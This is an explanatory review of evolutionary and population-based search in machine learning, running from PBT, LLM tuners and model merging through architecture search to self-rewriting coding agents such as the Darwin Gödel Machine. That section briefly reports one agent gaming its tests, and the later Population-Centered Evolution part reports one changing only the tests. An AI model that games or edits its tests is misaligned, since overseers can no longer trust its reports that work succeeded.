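Population-based training is poorly suited to pretraining leading language models. A population of 20 needs 20 runs, and a developer with enough computation for 20 runs will usually prefer to use it all on one, because larger models trained on more data tend to be better. Instead, developers tune small models and extrapolate to larger ones. For example, if the best learning rate is 0.008 for a model with 10 million weights, 0.004 for 100 million and 0.002 for a billion, it halves with each tenfold increase in size. If that pattern continues, the best rate for 100 billion weights is 0.0005.

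Testing settings on small models saves a great deal of computation. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 100 times as many weights needs about 10,000 times the computation. Twenty trials with a billion-weight model then use 0.2% as much computation as one run with 100 billion weights. Developers still try many settings and select the best, but only on small models. They then use a rule for how the best setting changes with size to choose the setting for the large model. The rule can fail if the trend changes beyond the sizes they tested.

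Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, takes much less computing and often uses reinforcement learning, so it suits PBT better. But Xu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, wrote in November 2026 that PBT had seen "little use" in post-training. They trained eight copies of a 4-billion-weight model on logic puzzles with PBT and eight with ordinary reinforcement learning, using about 2,100 GPU-hours for each group. Their version of PBT compares runs that have used the same amount of computing time, and it overwrites a run only if that run is far behind, because scores on small tests are noisy.

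The experiment used carefully tuned starting settings in one version and deliberately poor ones in the other. The table gives the average percentage of test puzzles solved across all eight runs, then the percentage solved by the run that did best on a separate validation set.

| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best run | Poor start, average | Poor start, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
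| Independent runs | 75.4 | 78.0 | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| PBT, copying only | 77.7 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Full PBT | 77.6 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.7 |

PBT made a very large difference when the starting settings were poor. When they were already tuned, it raised the average, but a developer who needs one good model would have gained only 0.1 points. Xu and colleagues report larger average gains on their other three benchmarks. But every independent run within a group used the same settings, so the experiment does not show whether PBT would beat eight runs that each used different settings. Random search might also have found better settings than the poor ones.

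Better settings explained only part of PBT's benefit. On another set of tasks, the researchers combined the PBT population's final settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. These models did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBT. The researchers also tried letting a language model decide which runs to copy and what to change, but found that such systems were still fragile and very sensitive to prompting.

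### Language models as tuners

A language model whose training data includes thousands of papers on training models might need only a few trials to find good settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They used *autoresearch*, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. Each method had 24 hours of training time, split into five-minute trials, to improve a model with about 50 million weights. The researchers repeated every search three times.

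Some methods, including CMA-ES and TPE, could change only 14 settings. CMA-ES, a relative of the evolution strategies used to train weights, draws candidates from a probability distribution around its current best guess, then moves and reshapes the distribution according to their scores. TPE, which is not evolutionary, builds a statistical model of which settings occur in good and bad trials. Other methods let a language model choose the settings or rewrite the training code freely. The researchers also built a hybrid, Centaur, in which CMA-ES runs the search, but a language model receives its distribution and may replace the proposed candidate in 30% of trials.

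All the methods started from an error of about 0.991 bits per byte of text. The table shows each method's average best error (lower is better) and how often its trials ran out of memory.

| Method | Error | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
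| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

The Qwen model stayed close to its starting point and barely improved when it could only choose settings. Editing code worked better, and a stronger model did better still with the same training time. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus fell short of the best classical method. But Opus trailed TPE by only 0.0002, and results varied by about ten times as much between repetitions, so with three repetitions of one task the two are tied.

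Centaur, the hybrid, has a more convincing lead, and the language model's knowledge helped in at least one trial. CMA-ES proposed processing 61 sequences at a time, and the language model changed this to 64, which suits the hardware. It also switched every layer to a form of attention that covers only recent tokens, which saves memory. The trial gave the best result so far. But when the Qwen model controlled 80% of trials instead of 30%, Centaur's error rose to 0.9902, higher than that of CMA-ES alone.

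Language models look much stronger when there are few trials. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each method five attempts to improve on a baseline in each of 30 machine-learning projects. On its scale, 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches a published reference result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305, while the best of three classical methods scored 0.018. But five trials give a statistical method very little data to learn from, and the benchmark counts the last trial instead of the best one. Counting the last trial especially disadvantages random search, because its last trial is no better informed than its first.

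Some of the apparent knowledge may also have a simple source. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) compared methods on tabular data with matched budgets and traced the language model's head start to a default configuration, not to the model itself. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) tested seven leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, on five optimisation tasks in October 2026. Models that did well on one task often did much worse on another, and more expensive models had little reliable advantage.

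Settings are also only a small part of what a designer can change. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 hours to improve scientific machine-learning systems. It did worse on every benchmark in the comparison when it could only run standard searches over the existing settings than when it could also change the training objective and the network's structure.

### Merging trained models

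Evolutionary search can also combine models after training has finished. Suppose two developers fine-tune copies of the same model, one for maths and one for Dutch. Subtracting the original weights, θ₀, from each new version gives two lists of changes, τ₁ and τ₂, called task vectors. A merged model has the weights

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each change to include. If a weight was 0.50 in the original, 0.58 in the maths model and 0.46 in the Dutch one, then λ₁ = 0.7 and λ₂ = 0.9 give 0.50 + 0.056 − 0.036 = 0.52. The search only has to find two numbers, however many billions of weights the models have. It tries different values, tests each merged model on sample problems and builds on the best.

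Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI made this approach widely known by merging a Japanese language model with English maths models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that their method can search for two kinds of recipe. The first mixes weights, as in the example. The second keeps the weights unchanged and sets a path through the layers of several models, which may be repeated or reordered. Gradient descent is unsuited to finding such a path because the path can't be changed in small steps.

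A merged model can be better at a task than either of its parents. *Model Merging* (2026) describes MERGE³, which combined an English maths model with variants of Mistral-7B for Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese. On translated school maths problems, the merged models were 10–20% more accurate than either parent, without further training. Testing candidates takes most of the computation, so *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a free library that estimates scores with little enough computation to run on modest hardware.

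The case for evolution as the search method is weaker than the case for merging itself. When the recipe consists only of mixing weights, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose each trial, gives competitive results with far fewer evaluations. *EvoGM* (2026) criticises existing evolutionary methods for relying on random changes. It keeps the rounds of selection but trains a generator to learn what makes a good recipe and propose the next mixing weights.

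## Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates a choice that merging leaves to people, namely which layers a network has, what each one computes and how they connect. Gradient descent can't directly turn one kind of layer into another, so the problem seemed to need trial and error. Google in particular used huge amounts of computation to evolve architectures, and in 2018 an evolved network set the accuracy record on ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition. Other researchers soon found that much simpler searches performed nearly as well.

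### Space, method and evaluation

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides NAS into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures that can be tried. The search method determines which to try next. The evaluation method estimates how good each one is, usually with far less computation than full training.

People settle a great deal when they define the space. In the NASNet space, which Google researchers built for image classifiers, the network is always a stack of repeated modules called cells, and the search designs only two kinds of cell. Each cell has five steps. A step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outputs. The operations include convolution, which looks for a small pattern across the whole image, and pooling, which summarises small patches of it. The first step can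 draw on two earlier results, the second on three, and so on up to six, so the number of possible cells is

(2 × 8)² × (3 × 8)² × … × (6 × 8)² ≈ 5.6 × 10¹⁴.

A pair of cells has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible designs, counting some equivalent ones more than once. But every available operation already works well in image classifiers, so even a random design is usually decent.

The first NAS systems trained every candidate separately to evaluate it, which took thousands of GPU-days. Researchers later reduced the computation by stopping weak candidates early or by sharing one set of weights among all candidates.

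### Regularised evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the NASNet space with a very simple algorithm. It starts with a population of 100 random architectures, all trained and scored, and then repeats five steps:

1. Draw 25 members of the population at random.
2. Copy the most accurate of them.
3. Make one random change to the copy, either replacing an operation or connecting a step to a different earlier result.
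4. Train this child for 25 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images of ten kinds of object, score it on images held back from training, and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member, however good it is.

The last step was new. *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) described an earlier Google system that drew two members of the population, removed the worse one and copied the better, so a high score could protect a network indefinitely. This is a problem because the same architecture can score better or worse each time it is trained. Suppose a mediocre architecture gets the best score by luck. A sample of 25 has a 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, chance of including it, so it will be the parent of roughly a fifth of all new candidates. Under the new rule this ends after 100 rounds, whereas it could continue for thousands if the search removed only the worst networks.

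Ageing removes the oldest member of the population, so an architecture can last only if it is passed on to children that also score well when trained from scratch. Real and colleagues tested this explanation for its advantage on an artificial problem whose only difficulty was noise, and ageing did better there too.

They also compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search under the same conditions. Each method had five runs of 20,000 candidate architectures and used the same code for training and scoring. The reinforcement learning method trained a second network to generate architectures and rewarded it for accurate ones. Each run took about seven days on 450 GPUs. Evolution improved fastest at first, but reinforcement learning caught up, and both ended ahead of random search. The evolved networks were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning but needed less computation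 to run.

The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, classified 82.8% of ImageNet images correctly. NASNet-A, a network of about the same size found by reinforcement learning, scored 82.7%, and the best hand-designed network in the comparison scored 81.5%. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A from 87 million to 469 million weights raised its accuracy by 1.1 points to a record 83.9%, a gain almost as large as its original 1.3-point lead over the best hand-designed network.

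### Random search and gradients

Li and Talwalkar suspected that many NAS papers had made random search look weak by giving it too few trials. Some had tried a single random architecture, and others 8 or 24. None of the 12 recent NAS papers they examined supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

One method combines random search with weight sharing. A single large network contains every operation in the search space. For each batch of training data, the system picks a random architecture, which is a path through the large network, and updates only the weights on that path. After this training, it can use the shared weights to score thousands of architectures without training each one separately, then train only the most promising from scratch.

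Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, had found a way to use gradient descent for the search itself. At each connection in the cell, DARTS runs all the possible operations and mixes their outputs:

output = Σ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′).

Each operation has an adjustable number, α. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, they contribute 67%, 24% and 9% of the mixture. The shares change smoothly with α, so gradient descent can adjust the α values. DARTS alternates between improving the network's weights on training data and improving the α values on separate validation data, then keeps only the strongest operations. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted both the weights and the α values on the combined data, the resulting network had an error of 4.16%, worse than random search.

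The table shows average errors on CIFAR-10. The figures for DARTS and the two random searches come from Li and Talwalkar's own runs, which used the same search space.

| Method | Error (%) | Search cost (GPU-days) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 2.55 | 3,150 | 2.8 |
| Hand design (Shake-Shake) | 2.56 | – | 26.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A) | 2.65 | 2,000 | 3.3 |
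| Gradient descent (DARTS) | 2.78 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03 | 9 | 2.2 |

Evolutionary search still had the lowest error, but it used more than 300 times as much computation as DARTS. Random search with weight sharing came within 0.07 points of DARTS, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs. It also needed almost as little computation as DARTS, so most of the reduction must have come from using less computation to evaluate each architecture, not from replacing evolution with gradients. A good search space also helped every method.

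### Evolving a learning algorithm from nothing

Evolution has a much larger advantage over random search when good candidates are rare. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *AutoML-Zero* by evolving complete learning algorithms from empty programs. Each candidate had separate parts for setting up its memory, making predictions and learning from the answers. The parts were built from 65 school-level mathematical operations, without derivatives or ready-made neural network components.

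On the simple task of fitting a linear formula to data, only about one in ten million random programs beat a standard hand-written method. Evolutionary search found such programs about five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. On data generated by small neural networks, it found a two-layer network and the backpropagation needed to train it, although in this experiment the researchers had restricted it to operations that such networks use.

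With the full list of operations, evolution produced an algorithm that told two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. It used several known techniques, such as averaging weights over the course of training. The algorithms also adapted to their tasks. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that fell over time, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more training time.

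AutoML-Zero shows that blind variation and selection can rediscover decades-old ideas in machine learning. It produced nothing that competed with the best methods of 2020, and its search space could not express convolution.

### Improving the Transformer

Later searches started from good human designs. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) filled its first population with copies of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models. To save computation, the search gave more training only to candidates that passed a series of hurdles. With 7 million weights, the evolved version scored 0.7 BLEU points higher than the original Transformer on translation.

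Cheaper methods soon matched evolutionary search. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the evolutionary search at up to $150,000. It describes a gradient-based search that cost about $1,250 and gave slightly better results in three of four runs. In *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a model chosen by random search scored 29.7 BLEU on English–German translation, compared with 29.8 for an Evolved Transformer of similar size.

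*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched at a lower level. Each candidate was a program made of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. The search tried about 25,000 candidates and scored each by how well it predicted text after a fixed amount of training time. At 1.9 billion weights, the resulting model matched a standard Transformer's performance using a third of the training computation.

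Two changes gave most of the benefit. One added a small convolution to the attention layers, and the other squared the output of ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The search had also made changes that did nothing, such as multiplying some values by −1.12, and a few that usually did harm. The researchers removed parts one at a time to see which were worth keeping.

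Squared ReLU is the clearest case of an evolved component in large language models. Nvidia uses it in its Nemotron models, including the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H that *BitSparse* (2026) examines and the Nemotron 3 design that *Training nGPT* (2026) builds on. In Nemotron-H, about 93% of squared ReLU's outputs are zero, which makes them easy to store compactly. The Evolved Transformer as a whole was not widely adopted.

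### The Lion optimiser

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used regularised evolution to look for a better optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They started from AdamW, the usual choice for language models. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. The evolved rule, Lion, keeps only one, m. For a gradient g, weight w and learning rate η, it computes

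u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g),
w ← w − η(u + λw),
m ← 0.99m + 0.01g,

where λ controls how strongly weights shrink toward zero. The sign function returns only +1 or −1 (or 0 for an input of exactly zero), so apart from the shrinking, every weight moves by the same amount.

This search included an unusually strong test of evolution. Random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's constants both did clearly worse than evolution, even with four times as much computation. But the winning programs did not always work on larger problems. The search tested each candidate with at most 20 minutes of training on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. In about half of 50 searches, candidates soon began to get worse on a larger task even as they improved on the small ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a series of larger tasks and then simplified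 the best one. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

Google adopted Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search ads. Lion saved up to four-fifths of the computation in image training, but on some large language datasets its developers found no significant difference from AdamW. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes a later comparison by another team in which AdamW slightly outperformed Lion, and warns that researchers tend to tune their own optimiser best. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned eleven optimisers and found that those that treat each weight separately, as Lion does, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW.

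Muon, a human-designed optimizer, is the more successful challenger to AdamW. It handles a layer's weights together as a matrix instead of one at a time, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained with a version of it. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank to about 10% in models with 1.2 billion weights, but *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports an advantage of 20–30% at that size for an improved version.

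### People as designers

The Transformer, which people designed in 2017, is the strongest evidence that this area does not need evolutionary search. The searches that improved on it depended on it as a starting point. In Primer's search space, 78% of random programs of the Transformer's length could not train for more than five minutes. Much of the later progress in language models came from larger models, more and better data, and changes that people devised, such as simpler normalisation and gated layers.

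But human researchers also try many things and keep what works. Wen and colleagues list ten optimisers whose inventors had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. After tuning AdamW properly, they found that none of the alternatives they tested was more than 1.4 times as fast. Experts had good reasons for each design, but they needed experiments to find out which ones helped and by how much. The history of the Transformer therefore shows that informed changes are much better than random ones, but it is weaker evidence that designers can do without selection.

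### Current uses

Developers now use NAS to fit existing models to particular hardware. Nvidia made its Llama-Nemotron Super model (2025) by shrinking a 70-billion-weight Llama model until it could run on a single H100 processor. The company trained a set of more efficient replacements for each layer, scored them separately, and used a mathematical solver to choose the best combination within limits on memory and speed. It did not evolve candidates over generations. The solver relies on the layers contributing almost independently, as does the searcher who tests each bit of the 20-bit string in turn.

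Academic researchers still evolve architectures from scratch, mostly at small scale. *A Transformer-based Neural Architecture Search Method* (2025) reports that an evolved model scored 34.79 BLEU on a small English–German dataset, compared with 33.25 for the best standard Transformer tested. The models had about 40 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

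In newer searches, a language model proposes the architecture. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) describes a search in which a 7-billion-weight model rewrote the code of image classifiers with different layer widths and was then trained further on its successes. Only 20 of its 220 proposals were valid networks. The best reached 31.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, compared with 25.0% for the best network in the starting population. But each network had only one pass over the training data, and the study didn't test further random changes to the starting population for comparison. The experiment therefore can't show that the language model was better than random mutation.

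*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of eight cooperating AI agents that starts from stronger baselines. The system reproduces methods from papers at leading AI conferences and then tries to improve them, with one agent checking for invalid shortcuts. It beat the original results of 105 papers, by nearly 10% on average and in about five hours per paper. Some of its changes were to the architecture and others to the algorithm or settings. Measuring how much the new architectures contributed would require comparing them with the original methods after five more hours of ordinary tuning.

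## Quality-diversity and open-ended search

The architecture searches all kept the candidates with the best scores. But a higher score doesn't always bring a search closer to its goal, as the engineers in Berlin found when their plate got stuck in an S-shaped fold. The route to a good solution may pass through candidates that score worse than a dead end. Some researchers have therefore built searches that keep candidates because they are different. Quality-diversity search looks for many good candidates that differ from one another, while open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and useful things without a fixed final goal. Recent versions evolve AI agents that rewrite their own code.

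### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive when following the score leads the search away from the goal. Their example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together. They use the term "stepping stones" for the candidates that lead to a solution. These may look nothing like the solution, and they are harder to recognise in advance when the goal is more ambitious.

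They tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, and evolution changed the network's weights and connections. One version of the search scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. But the maze had dead ends that ran towards the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. Robots in the dead ends scored well, so the search kept producing variations of them.

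Another version ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. The novelty of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing points in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots. With k = 2, a robot that finishes 1 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores 2, and one that finishes 10 and 14 units away scores 12. Once many robots have reached a dead end, finishing there earns very little, so the search moves on.

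Novelty search solved a hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40, and one that selected robots at random solved it in 4. On an easier maze, novelty search and the goal-based search always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the goal-based search needed about 56,000.

Novelty search depends heavily on what counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search could treat robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical, and it solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. When they removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always be novel by reaching a new spot in the empty space outside. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better there, with 2 successes in 100 runs.

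A designer with a map of the maze would plan the route. The experiment therefore supports using variation and selection when designers can't tell which candidates will lead to a solution. More capable designers should be in that position less often on any given problem, but they may still be in it on problems nobody has solved before.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

Novelty search ignores quality when choosing which candidates to keep. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) describe MAP-Elites, a method that searches for quality as well as diversity. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features in which candidates should differ. MAP-Elites divides each feature into ranges to form a grid and keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell. AlphaEvolve's program archive is partly based on this method.

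Suppose an engineer wants fast robots of various builds, and sets up a grid with two heights and three weights. The search begins by testing four random designs. Two are short and light, with speeds of 3 and 5, so only the faster one stays. The others are a short, medium-weight robot with a speed of 2 and a tall, heavy one with a speed of 4.

In each round, the search picks an occupied cell at random, changes a copy of the robot there, and measures the copy's speed, height and weight. The copy enters the cell that matches its own build if the cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Four rounds might go like this (the numbers are invented):

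| Round | Parent | Child | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, medium weight, speed 2 | Tall, medium weight, speed 1 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Tall, medium weight, speed 1 | Tall, light, speed 6 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | Short, light, speed 5 | Short, light, speed 4 | Discarded |
| 4 | Tall, light, speed 6 | Tall, medium weight, speed 7 | Replaces the robot with speed 1 |

The grid now holds these speeds:

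| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 2 | Empty |
| Tall | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The fastest robot descends from the two slowest. The child in round 1 was the worst design so far, but it survived because it competed only with robots of its own build. A search that always varied the fastest robot would have begun with the short, light one and never produced that lineage.

In round 4, a robot from one cell produced a better robot for another, which Mouret and Clune call goal switching. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search for that cell did. But the grid can have only a few features, since six features with ten ranges each give a million cells. People also have to choose the features, and a promising design can still lose its place if it is unusual in a way the grid doesn't record.

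### Inventing the problems too

MAP-Elites varies the solutions to a fixed problem. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built a system that also invents problems. The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot to walk across, with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. POET starts with a flat course and an untrained neural network, and builds up a population of 20 courses, each paired with its own network.

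POET makes new courses by changing the obstacles on courses that its networks can already cross. It rejects any new course on which the robot scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy); a score of 230 counts as solving the course. It gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones. Each network then trains on its own course with evolution strategies, the method that other researchers later applied to language models. POET also occasionally tests every network on all the other courses. If a network outscores the one assigned to a course, POET replaces the assigned network with a copy of the better one.

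These transfers can help in ways that would be hard to plan. In one run, a robot on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch, and extra training alone did not get it to stand. POET copied its network to a new course with small stumps, where the robot stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. The upright walker then replaced the crouching one on the flat course and, after more training, scored 349 instead of 309.

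Wang and colleagues took five of POET's courses and trained new networks directly on each. None scored above 40. The robots typically stopped in front of an obstacle, because falling lost them 100 points and standing still lost them almost none. Training on a series of steadily harder courses worked on many of the easier targets but failed on the harder ones. POET itself solved no courses in the hardest class when the researchers turned off transfers.

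The tests favoured POET in two ways. They used only courses that POET had already solved, and POET can't be relied on to solve a course that someone else chooses. Networks trained on the series of harder courses got as much training as POET had spent on the target course and its direct ancestors, but POET had also trained networks on many other courses during the same run. The experiment without transfers avoids both problems, so it is the best evidence that keeping many paths open helped.

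### Novel to whom?

POET's designers hoped that such systems could keep innovating forever, which requires a way to tell real innovation from endless change. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for a particular observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting the T-th product after seeing the first t.

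- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops watching will eventually face products that are harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. An observer who watches for longer predicts each future product better.

A television showing random static fails the novelty test because a viewer who has learned the static's statistics has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability test because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

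Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from it and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in it. A system can also stop being open-ended over time. DeepMind trained an agent called AdA on a space of 25 billion task variants, and its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month.

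Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, since it has to keep making discoveries that people can't. They say that a language model trained on fixed data is not open-ended, because an observer could in principle learn everything the data contain. But their definition doesn't require evolution, and they count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding new strategies by playing against itself. Even if they are right, a superhuman intelligence might make its discoveries by reasoning and experiment, without a population of candidates.

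The definition also leaves the observer to decide which features of a product are worth predicting, and a computer needs some way to make that choice. An agent could learn endless tasks that nobody would care about. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model to judge which of the learnable tasks are also interesting, because it has learned from human writing what people find worthwhile. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes new tasks as program code. In a separate prompt, a language model compares each task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new.

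This is far more flexible than measuring distances between finishing points. But the search then also reflects human taste, so it could overlook a stepping stone that nobody has yet had reason to find interesting.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

If a system can invent its own tasks, it might also improve the agent that solves them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003 as a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for AI agents. For example, a new testing tool may help one language model but hinder another.

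Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Each candidate is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it prompts, tools and a way of working. The model stays fixed and only the surrounding code evolves. The first agent was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round has four steps:

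1. The system picks a parent from an archive of past agents.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

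An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children is picked with a probability proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

The first factor is larger for agents with high scores, and the second is larger for agents with few children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it.

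Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short pieces of text. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents.

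Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. These Polyglot scores come from a smaller set of tasks, so they differ from the 30.7% above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always vary the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always vary the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but it is a weak test of whether variety helps because it also lost selection by score. It had to build on its latest working agent, however badly that agent scored. A fairer comparison is the version that always varied its best agent, which the full system beat by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Self-modification had a similar effect, as the early gains soon tapered off when the first agent made all the changes.

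These comparisons used unequal budgets. One run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. On Polyglot, 8 points is only four tasks out of 50, though three repetitions of the full system gave similar scores, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The improvements did not always carry over to other models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of the benchmark's tasks with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini gained only a little over one point when it used either of two Claude models. Some changes probably made up for the weaknesses of a particular model. Selection can also reward cheating, and one agent in a side experiment gamed its tests.

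OpenHands, an existing open-source coding agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model, which is about as good as the best agent found by the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaced human design work with two weeks of automated trials, but it didn't find anything clearly beyond what human designers could produce.

### Learning from the whole population

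Later systems try to get more out of each trial. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates each agent by all its descendants because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good they will be. Group-Evolving Agents lets a small group of parent agents share their records of tasks and past changes.

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a population of agents often solves many more tasks than its best agent does alone. The paper defines a population's coverage as the share of tasks that at least one of its agents solves. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the population solved 9 more of the 60 tasks than its best agent did.

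Population-Centered Evolution compares what all the agents did on the same task before changing any of them. Of 17 records from one SWE-bench task, 6 showed a correct solution, 10 showed no change to the program, and 1 showed changes only to the tests. More retries had not reliably fixed the problem. The comparison showed that agents could finish without checking whether they had produced anything, so the system added that check and a limited number of repair attempts.

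Yan and colleagues compared the two methods using the same language models, starting agent and number of rounds. The gap is the population's coverage minus its best agent's score during the search. The last column shows the chosen agent's final success rate on a larger set of tasks.

| Benchmark | Method | Gap (points) | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Group-Evolving Agents | 14.2 | 68.9% |
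| SWE-bench | Population-Centered Evolution | 10.0 | 72.1% |
| Polyglot | Group-Evolving Agents | 14.4 | 90.8% |
| Polyglot | Population-Centered Evolution | 0.6 | 96.7% |

The new method also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot. Giving the system a separate summary of each agent's record, without comparing the records, helped little.

Luck also widens the gap, just as repeated attempts raise pass@k, so the gap reflects more than unused discoveries. When Yan and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent from Group-Evolving Agents five more times, it solved 92% of the 60 tasks on average and each task at least once. A single agent's average score can therefore be 8 points below the share of tasks it solves over several tries. The average over repeated runs is a better measure than the gap, and Population-Centered Evolution led by 4 points on that average on both benchmarks.

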